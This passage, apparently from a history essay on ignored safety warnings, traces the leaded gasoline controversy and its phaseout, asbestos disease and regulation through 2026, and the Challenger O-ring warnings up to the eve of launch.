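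The same report warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that conditions could become very different once the fuel was widespread. The committee urged Congress to pay for continuing studies under the Surgeon General, but Congress never did. These studies may have been the cheapest fix available, because they required only a modest budget for doctors and no ban or substitute.

### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

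Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, took over the research at the industry's expense. He argued that the body naturally absorbs and gets rid of lead, that lead is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. He gave volunteers measured amounts of lead to eat or breathe, and from the results arrived at thresholds of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these levels to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

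*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces Kehoe's rule of argument to 1925. The rule put the burden of proof on the warner, so the industry could continue and regulate itself until critics produced hard facts about harm. Henderson had asked for the opposite, that nobody introduce such a substance for general use until it was proved harmless. Kehoe's rule has some merit, since people can raise an alarm about almost anything. But it works only if somebody independent is looking for the harm, and almost nobody looked for four decades.

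The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who was trying to work out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair kept getting into his samples. After learning to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. Kehoe had shown that everyone had some lead in their body, but Patterson argued in 1965 that the amount was not natural. He estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech.

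That estimate may have been too low. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives a preindustrial blood lead level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. In the late 1970s, White American children aged three to five averaged 14.9 and Black children 20.8, both roughly a thousand times as much.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. They testified against each other in the Senate in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and Caltech board members from the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later measurements in Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported his findings. But Patterson had shown only that exposure to lead was enormous, so Kehoe could still say that nobody had shown it was making the public ill.

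Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, looked for harm in children who had no symptoms by measuring the lead in the dentine of their teeth, which records past exposure that a blood test misses. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts that in 1979 he and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, on measures of verbal and auditory processing, and in classroom behaviour. Poor children often have more lead in their bodies and also score lower for other reasons, so one study could not establish that lead caused the lower scores. In 1990 Needleman pooled twelve later studies, and the association held at blood lead levels far below Kehoe's threshold.

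### Missing evidence or suppressed evidence

Acute tetraethyl lead poisoning was front-page news in 1924, but some accounts treat the early worries as reasonable guesses that nobody could yet support. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* takes this view and dates the first clinical studies showing toxic effects in humans to 1969, citing a paper on the same acute poisoning. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* makes the more careful claim that there was no convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures until 1979.

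Other writers accuse the industry of suppression. Type Investigations (2000) argues that lead companies sponsored flawed research and, with their hired experts, threatened and defamed the independent scientists who later exposed it. The archives support part of this charge. The Ethyl Corporation had a contractual veto over a government study. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, was a paid consultant to Ethyl while he advised a workers' health group that opposed leaded gasoline, and he secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government. He also drafted an editorial declaring leaded gasoline completely safe, which the *American Journal of Public Health* printed without his name.

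It is fairer to accuse the companies of preventing evidence of harm from being gathered, or at least of making sure that they would be the ones to look for it, than of suppressing warnings. Asbestos manufacturers had similar influence over research into their product. Newspapers reported the warnings about leaded gasoline at length, and there is no sign that anyone in 1925 hid proof that exhaust harmed the public. Vaughan and most of the other public health experts at the conference seem to have believed what they said.

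Even a properly funded study might have missed the harm for a while, because the harm appeared as small differences between children, and the Ohio study had examined only working men. But doctors already knew that lead was especially dangerous to children. *Round and Round It Goes* notes that by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted leaded paint based on the medical literature.

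### The American phasedown

Unleaded gasoline reached most American drivers because lead ruins catalytic converters, a reason that had little to do with lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other exhaust pollutants deeply, and they met the limits with these converters, which turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into less harmful gases on a metal-coated surface in the exhaust pipe. Lead coats the metal and stops it from working. From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to sell unleaded fuel, and most new cars from the 1975 model year needed it.

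GM had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it no longer profited from the lead additive when it began to need unleaded gasoline. Needleman's best-known study was still five years away.

The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the remaining leaded gasoline, this time on health grounds, and a federal court upheld the order in 1976. In 1978, 1982 and 1985, the industry tried to reverse the reductions, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that fought the industry.

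Leaded fuel was often cheaper, and by the 1980s some drivers were putting it into cars with catalytic converters, which it destroyed. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) names this fuel switching, along with engine tampering, as a major reason for tightening the lead limit. In March 1985 the EPA ordered the limit cut from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.5 in July and 0.1 in January 1986. It still allowed some lead because lead protects the valve seats of some older engines. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, says the EPA had concluded that those engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon.

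*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's own analysis, set out the economic case. The agency expected eliminating lead to cost more than $500 million a year. *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, from the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site, reports that benefits already exceeded costs by $700 million in 1985, mostly through lower medical and car maintenance bills. A 2018 EPA review of 15 such analyses credits the recommendation with raising net benefits by $6.7 billion. The two totals must include different things. The difference is most likely lead's effect on adults' blood pressure, which could be worth a great deal of money but was still uncertain, and the EPA was asking for more information about it when it announced the new limit.

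Even the smaller figure makes the fix a bargain. Preparing all 15 analyses cost about $10 million.

The EPA let refiners trade lead credits. A refinery that used less lead than the limit earned credits for the difference and could sell them to one that used more, so the total stayed the same while the refineries that could cut most cheaply cut first. In 1985 the agency also let refiners bank credits for later use, which rewarded early reductions and gave refiners with old equipment time to install what they needed to raise octane without lead.

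Children's blood lead levels fell as the amount of lead in gasoline fell. Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8% of American children under six had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) reports a share of about 1% among those born from 2011 to 2015. Reductions of lead in paint, pipes and food cans also contributed to the drop.

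The United States banned lead in road fuel on 1 January 1996, according to Electrek's *EGEB* (2021), but a 1986 limit had already removed over 90% of the lead from each leaded gallon, so 1986 is the more useful adoption date. The American lag is then 61 years if the fix dates from 1925, or about 11 years if it dates from the arrival of cars that needed unleaded fuel.

### From Japan to Algeria

Japan became the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, in 1986, and the European Union had largely followed by 2000. China banned it in July 2000. The United Nations began a campaign against it in 2002. Health Policy Watch reports that, by the UN's count, 117 countries still used it then, but the LEAD Group, an Australian charity, quotes the campaign's partnership as putting the number at 82. By either count, most of these countries were poor or middle-income.

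Several things seem to have held them back. Countries with older cars had few catalytic converters to protect, so they lacked the reason American carmakers had for wanting unleaded gasoline. Some had old refineries that relied on lead to raise octane. Type Investigations also accuses sellers of tetraethyl lead of turning to poorer countries as Western sales fell, and says some of these countries used more lead per gallon than had been typical in the West.

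Governments also may not have known they had a problem. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that people in China considered childhood lead poisoning a problem of industrialised countries until researchers tested children in Shanghai between 1988 and 1996. Shanghai began phasing out leaded gasoline in 1997. The share of children there with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 25.7% in 1998 and 5.8% by 2006.

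Governments often phased out leaded gasoline quickly once they decided to act. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa sold it in 2002 and none did by 2006, so technical obstacles can't explain most of the earlier delay there. The last few countries took longer. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling it by 2016, Yemen and Iraq followed, and Algeria used up its last stocks in July 2021, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*.

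### Two headline estimates

News reports of the Algerian ban said that ending leaded gasoline would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The number is an estimate, not a count of recorded deaths, and comes from a study led from California State University, Northridge, for the UN Environment Programme. Researchers generally make such estimates by taking the fall in average blood lead, applying the extra risk of heart disease and stroke associated with higher blood lead in surveys, and multiplying by the population. Because the population here is most of the world, a small error in the risk can change the estimate by a very large number of deaths.

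UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* reports that the same study credits the phaseout with 58 million fewer crimes and savings of $2.4 trillion a year, about 4% of the world economy. Lead's link to crime is much less certain than its link to heart disease, so the savings figure is less reliable than the figure for deaths.

The American stock-car racing organisation NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel in 2007, which provided an independent check on whether leaded exhaust kills adults. Before the switch, counties with race tracks had almost the same death rates as counties without them. Afterwards their rates fell significantly lower, and neighbouring counties improved less, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This makes a large global death toll more believable, but it can't confirm the figure of 1.2 million.

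The other famous number is the 824 million IQ points that Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. McFarland and colleagues started from blood tests of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. There were no national tests before 1976, so they worked out how blood lead had tracked leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993 and projected the relationship back to 1940. For the share of children below 5 micrograms per decilitre, their equation was:

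share = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)L + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)L²

L is leaded gasoline consumption in that year. The researchers did the same for six higher bands of blood lead and used the results to sort everyone alive in 2015 by their likely exposure in early childhood. They then multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss associated with that much lead in an earlier pooled analysis of several countries.

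The total averages 2.6 IQ points per person, but people born from 1966 to 1970 lost an estimated 5.9 points on average. The method assumes that gasoline predicted blood lead as well in 1950 as in 1980, and that the pooled analysis measured the effect of lead rather than poverty. The researchers think they may have underestimated the loss, because blood tests miss lead stored in bone.

The 824 million figure includes damage from every source of childhood lead, although people often attribute it to leaded gasoline alone. Even with no leaded gasoline (L = 0), the equation predicts that 13% of children would be above 5 micrograms.

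### Lead in aviation fuel

Many small piston-engined aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel, though jets do not. The common grade, 100 "low lead", contains up to about 2 grams of lead per gallon, similar to the amount in the first leaded gasoline and about twenty times the limit the EPA set for cars in 1986. Many of these engines need high-octane fuel to prevent knock, which is far more dangerous in flight than on the road.

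The US Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel for the whole piston fleet in 2022, and in 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The federal government and the industry aim to eliminate leaded aviation fuel in the United States by the end of 2030. Airports, fuel suppliers and aircraft owners would bear most of the cost of switching, while much of the benefit would go to children who live near runways.

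## Asbestos, 1898 to 2026

Asbestos, like tetraethyl lead, worked very well. It is a group of minerals made of fine fibres that don't burn and that workers can spin and weave like cotton. Commercial mining of the most common type, chrysotile or white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879. Within 20 years manufacturers had developed over 100 asbestos products, and they later used it in boiler insulation, brake linings, cement pipe and roofing sheets. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history for the European Environment Agency, cites a 1919 claim that the material could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

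One fix was to keep asbestos dust out of the air with covers, water and extractor fans. Bartrip (1998) recounts in *Too little, too late* that an inspector praised the ventilation at one very large Lancashire works in 1906, so dust control dates from then at the latest. The other fix was to use a different material. Many American oil refineries had mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses. Some chlorine plants still use asbestos.

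### How asbestos causes disease

Asbestos fibres split lengthwise into fibres thin enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs. In asbestosis, scar tissue grows between the air sacs wherever the dust settles, then slowly contracts. The lungs have so much spare capacity that a worker may notice nothing until it is gone and shortness of breath begins.

Asbestos also causes lung cancer, typically 20 to 25 years after first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, typically appears after about 40 years. It can follow only months of exposure and usually kills within a year. One London surgeon died of it at 47, having breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under the hospital where he trained. Scientists still don't fully understand how the fibres cause cancer, but long, thin, durable ones seem to be the most dangerous. Smoking multiplies the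 risk of lung cancer from asbestos. In a 1979 study, asbestos alone raised the risk about 5 times, smoking alone 10 times, and the two together more than 50 times.

These delays hid the harm in two ways. First, by the time workers fell ill from the dust, their factory was usually cleaner, so managers could blame the deaths on past conditions. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Second, sick workers left, while healthy older ones stayed and made the work seem safe. In the 1980s, for example, workers at British asbestos plants told Gee, then a union safety adviser, about retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party.

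### The warnings before 1930

The British factory inspectors' report for 1898 named asbestos as one of four dusty trades that were harming workers' lungs. Adelaide Anderson, who led the women inspectors, described a factory with no ventilation, where people did by hand what machines could have done with less dust. Her colleague Lucy Deane wrote that Thomas Legge, the medical inspector, had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles.

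The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man with badly scarred lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had worked in the room when he started and he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now more careful about dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody traced the other nine workers. In France that year, a factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for capturing the dust.

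Bartrip thinks historians make too much of these early reports. Anderson's 1899 remarks on asbestos took up less than six lines of a 536-page volume, and the leading textbooks on industrial disease barely mentioned asbestos. A survey in 1910–11 found no serious hazard, and an inquiry in 1917 found nothing new. He is right that the early reports weren't enough evidence to condemn an industry, but they were enough to justify tracing nine people, which would have cost very little. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

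In 1928 doctors in Glasgow treated an asbestos worker for lung scarring that no other dust or infection could explain, and the government finally ordered a proper study. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) covered 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, excluded anyone whose earlier job might explain the damage and found definite scarring in 95 of the 363 (26.2%).

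| Years employed | Workers examined | With scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 to 9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10 to 14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15 to 19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had picked long-serving workers, so he warned against treating 26.2% as the rate for the industry. His corrected estimate was a little under one in eight. Most of the workforce had been in the industry for less than five years, which helps to explain why so few people had noticed the disease. Even the corrected figure was probably too low, because nearly everyone he examined was still well enough to work.

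He expected that energetic dust control would greatly reduce the disease within about ten years.

### The 1931 rules and the people they left out

The Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 required dust control in asbestos factories, and the government introduced medical checks and compensation for asbestosis alongside them. According to Gee and Greenberg, no country had done this before. But the rules covered only parts of manufacturing and did not protect the people who fitted insulation, cut asbestos board or worked in shipyards and on building sites.

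The design of the 1930 study helps explain the gap. Merewether left out people who breathed mixed dust because he wanted to be sure that asbestos caused the scarring. That was good science, but it meant that nobody had measured the risk to most people who handled asbestos products. Julian Peto, an epidemiologist who studied asbestos cancers, later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

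The standard inside the factories was also weak. Inspectors and manufacturers agreed that a process needed special measures if it made more dust than ordinary spinning, where Merewether had found relatively little disease. But spinners also developed asbestosis at a high rate after about 15 years, compared with about five years in the dustier jobs. Merewether had said that dust needed to fall below the level those spinners had breathed. The committee may have thought that spinning rooms had already become clean enough.

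The manufacturers helped write the technical recommendations, which the Trades Union Congress saw only afterwards. Bartrip defends the process, pointing out that the law required consultation and that Legge, by then the unions' medical adviser, admired the ventilation designs. Enforcement is harder to defend, since there were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

If dust control dates from 1906, Britain took 25 years to require it by law in asbestos factories and around 80 to seriously tighten the rules for people who used asbestos products.

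### The evidence on cancer

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in people with asbestosis in the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. In Britain the strongest early evidence came from Turner Brothers, an asbestos manufacturer in Rochdale. The company's doctor had looked for extra lung cancers three times and found none, though he admitted he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. Doll compared them with deaths in the general population, and reported in 1955 that people who had worked with the dust for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer.

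His result could not show whether the 1931 rules had worked, because few people had worked only in the cleaner conditions for long enough to develop cancer.

In South Africa, a local doctor noticed several cases of mesothelioma, normally a very rare cancer, near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. The two men toured the area asking families and colleagues about the dead. Of 47 people with mesothelioma, 45 had been in contact with asbestos, including some who had only played on waste dumps as children. That share proves little by itself, because many healthy people in a mining district have also been in contact with asbestos. But Wagner's 1960 paper was hard to dismiss because so many cases of such a rare disease had turned up in one place.

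A 1965 London study by Newhouse and Thompson helped to establish the link between asbestos and mesothelioma in a city with no mines. Of 76 patients with mesothelioma, more than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of the same asbestos factory.

In New York, Irving Selikoff used trade union records after the company refused to give him its own. In 1964 he and his colleagues reported on 392 insulation workers who had started at least 20 years earlier. Of these, 339 (86%) had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. The British rules had not covered workers like these, who used asbestos rather than manufacturing it. At the conference where Selikoff presented his findings, a study of the regulated parts of Turner Brothers' factory suggested that the danger there might have been "completely eliminated".

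### What the companies knew

Many internal papers of Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, became public during an American lawsuit in the 1990s. They show that directors tried to stop Doll from publishing. Gee and Greenberg also report that the industry had two unpublished American studies showing extra respiratory cancers in mice. Tweedale and Hansen's *Protecting the Workers* (1998) says that the leading firms knew by the 1940s that an unusually large number of asbestos workers were dying of lung cancer.

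Some doctors knew it too, and the Chief Inspector of Factories had mentioned such cases in his public reports. But the companies had the best records, and when they withheld or blocked research, outsiders had only scattered cases to argue from. Much as with lead under Robert Kehoe's rule, critics had to prove harm while the industry held much of the evidence.

Historians agree about more of this than the tone of their exchanges suggests. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to two of his critics, Bartrip accepts that the 1931 rules covered too few processes and people and set too loose a standard for dust. He thinks these faults are clear mainly in hindsight, while his critics attribute more of them to negligence. His *History of asbestos related disease* (2004) adds that the rules seemed to have worked until the 1960s. Bartrip's defence is fairly convincing for 1931, but much less so after 1955, when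 Turner & Newall had Doll's figures and had tried to suppress them.

The companies also had little financial reason to switch to other materials. Turner Brothers made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, while its payments to widows of men with asbestosis, as little as £1 a week, had hardly changed since the 1930s. The companies kept the profits, and workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the harm. This kept asbestos cheap, and industry cartels also slowed the spread of substitutes.

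### The bans in Europe

By the mid-1960s most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but *The Lancet* still argued in 1967 that banning such a valuable material would be "ludicrous". That was partly a claim about whether other materials could do the same jobs, which doctors had no special expertise to judge. Sweden tested that claim when its regulators banned crocidolite, or blue asbestos, in 1973, and *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* traces how the country reached a near-total ban.

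Britain moved more slowly. New rules in 1969 set a dust limit that did not account for cancer, and Peto later estimated that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that level. In 1979 a government inquiry recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. The government carried out the inquiry's recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, roughly 25 years after substitutes became available for most uses. The European Union agreed a ban the same year and gave its members until 2005 to implement it.

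A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. The potential savings were clearly large, although Greenpeace is a campaign group and substitutes were less developed in 1965.

Canada, which still mined asbestos, challenged France's 1997 ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that people could use asbestos safely with proper controls. The judges rejected this argument in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001, because nobody had shown that such controls worked for workers such as builders and brake mechanics. They also ruled that a government may rely on respected scientists who are in the minority, and need not quantify the risk.

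### The American ban

In 1989 the US EPA ordered a phaseout of most asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence and had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to control the risk. Because a ban is among the most burdensome forms of regulation, the agency had to show that milder measures would not be enough.

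*Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* (2026) says the decision froze federal regulation of asbestos for about 35 years. But Americans largely stopped using it. Flanagan (2026), in the US Geological Survey summary *Asbestos*, reports that consumption of raw fibre fell from 803,000 tons in 1973 to 310 tons in 2021, and attributes the fall to health worries, legal liability and new technology. Johns Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims against it. So lawsuits brought about much of the decline that the ban was meant to cause, but only after the people suing had fallen ill.

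Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, with long deadlines for some. The main user was the chlorine industry, which has until 2036 to replace its last asbestos filters. One producer, Olin, said that no acceptable replacements were available and that a ban would threaten the chlorine supply, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*. Flanagan lists two alternatives, so the obstacle is probably the cost and time of converting old plants.

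In June 2025 the EPA said it would spend about 30 months reconsidering its rule phasing out chrysotile asbestos. It dropped that plan three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Industry groups were still suing because they thought the rule went too far, and unions and health groups because they thought it didn't go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had shown it had a right to sue, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

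The rule therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, under the same law.

### Asbestos today

Flanagan estimates that mines produced 960,000 tons of asbestos in 2025, about a fifth of the 1980 total. Russia produced 310,000 tons, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. Builders in Asia use much of this asbestos in cement pipe and roofing. The Russian figure is doubtful. The Geological Survey first put Russia's 2024 output at 600,000 tons, then cut that to about 307,000. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), by the campaign group IBAS, quotes newer information suggesting that production never really fell.

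Estimates of deaths vary widely. Chemical Processing links chrysotile to more than 40,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States. In the mid-1990s, British officials estimated about 3,000 asbestos cancer deaths a year and rising. That is less than half the US figure per person, so the two estimates probably use different methods. Most people now dying from asbestos breathed the dust decades ago, and today's bans will not have their full effect on deaths until the middle of the century.

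Listing chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, would require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent, but would not ban it. Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, but listing requires consensus. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Six countries blocked the listing again in May 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025), and members will reconsider it at a meeting planned for April 2027 in Panama City.

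## The Challenger O-rings, 1977 to 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died within minutes. The cause was a leak in a booster joint whose design NASA engineers had called unacceptable in 1977. Most of what follows comes from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission.

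### How the joint worked

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Each was a steel tube too long to move in one piece, so Morton Thiokol, which made them in Utah, shipped each in four segments full of fuel. Workers stacked the segments at the launch site, which left three "field joints" in each booster and six on each shuttle.

At a field joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. Putty on the inner side kept burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first (primary) O-ring tightly into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

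The pressure bent the tang and clevis apart, which engineers called joint rotation, although Thiokol had expected it to close the gap between them. The gap was fully open about 0.6 seconds after ignition, so the rings had to seal almost immediately. Thiokol estimated in 1985 that the secondary ring would seal if it was needed in the first 0.17 seconds, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

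Cold made this worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. Assembly squashed the rings, and they had to spring back to follow the metal as it moved. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In small-scale tests after the accident, described by the Rogers Commission, rings with a starting gap of 0.004 inches did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently, with no gas escaping, only at 55°F. With a starting gap of 0.020 inches, they usually sealed even at 25°F. So the danger on a cold day also depended on how tightly the segments fit.

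### The warnings

In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a casing at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The casing held, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble and scheduled no follow-up tests. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed. That October one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended redesigning the tang. He also wrote two memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. Thiokol apparently never got either memo, and the commission found no reply from the Marshall engineer who received them.

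Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, but the erosion went unmentioned in the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement. Several managers continued to believe that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

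Gas burned the rings again in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. NASA's own leak tests probably caused some of the damage. Technicians tested each joint by pumping in air, and the higher pressure they had recently adopted blew more holes in the putty.

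In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a record cold spell with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. The grease between the rings was black over an arc of 110 degrees. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such leaks more likely. Thiokol's analysis was 18 pages long at Marshall, but only a single chart, which did not mention temperature, reached NASA's top-level review.

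Thiokol then tested how well a compressed ring could follow metal moving away from it at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The results were alarming because even 2.4 seconds was four times as long as the joint took to open, but they were hard to interpret because shuttles had flown safely at 75°F. Presumably, gas pressure usually pushed the primary ring into place before the gap grew too wide.

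That June, inspectors took apart a booster's nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had eroded the secondary ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that applies until someone solves the problem or explains why it will not recur. He waived it for every flight that followed.

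On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He began the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, by saying that he wanted management to be fully aware of how serious the erosion was. He wrote that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the company could lose a flight and the launch pad. He asked for a team to work on the problem full time.

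The redesign was already under way before Challenger's last flight. Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985 and gave NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint, and Marshall began buying casings to test new ones. But a briefing at NASA headquarters that month concluded that flights could safely continue in the meantime. The task force struggled to get help from the rest of the company, and one member, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission that he did so because he was asked to.

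### Two fixes and their costs

The easy fix was to wait for warmer weather. On 27 January, Thiokol first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon, and later that night it formally recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. That would have meant another scrubbed countdown and perhaps a few days' delay, an ordinary setback for NASA, which had scrubbed a launch that same day because of crosswinds. Mulloy worried that a 53°F limit could hold up the shuttle until April, but the three previous launches in January and February had all met it, with joints at 53°F, 57°F and 58°F.

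The thorough fix was to stop flying until Thiokol had rebuilt the joint, which by 1985 was expensive. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design at Thiokol, wrote that some of the long-term solutions would take several years, and recommended thicker shims and fatter O-rings in the meantime. Grounding the fleet for that long would have left satellites waiting for launch and lost NASA customers. The accident killed seven people, destroyed an orbiter that cost about $1.7 billion to replace, and grounded the fleet for 32 months anyway.

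Rebuilding the joint would have been much cheaper in 1977, when Thiokol had not finished machining the casings and no shuttle had flown. Each year of flying made stopping more expensive. The warning date and the fix date for the redesign are both 1977, because Ray proposed a workable approach that year. The remedy of waiting for warm weather dates from early 1985, when Thiokol first connected the leaks with cold.

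The astronauts could not weigh any of this. After the accident, John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about." Here too, the burden and the benefit fell on different people, because managers would have had to answer for a delay that protected the crew.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony. Forecasters expected a low of about 22°F overnight and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 the next morning. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, who asked for a recommendation from the engineers rather than the managers. On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme,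 but Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had faxed about 14 charts, some handwritten, covering past damage to the O-rings, tests of how quickly the rings sprang back, and the danger that cold would delay the seal. Lund presented the last chart, a recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F.

Somebody on the call objected that an October flight had also leaked, with its joints at 75°F. Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights and replied that the leak on the cold flight was far worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The 53°F limit was also open to criticism, since it was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had leaked badly. NASA officials later said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together," according to the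 Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

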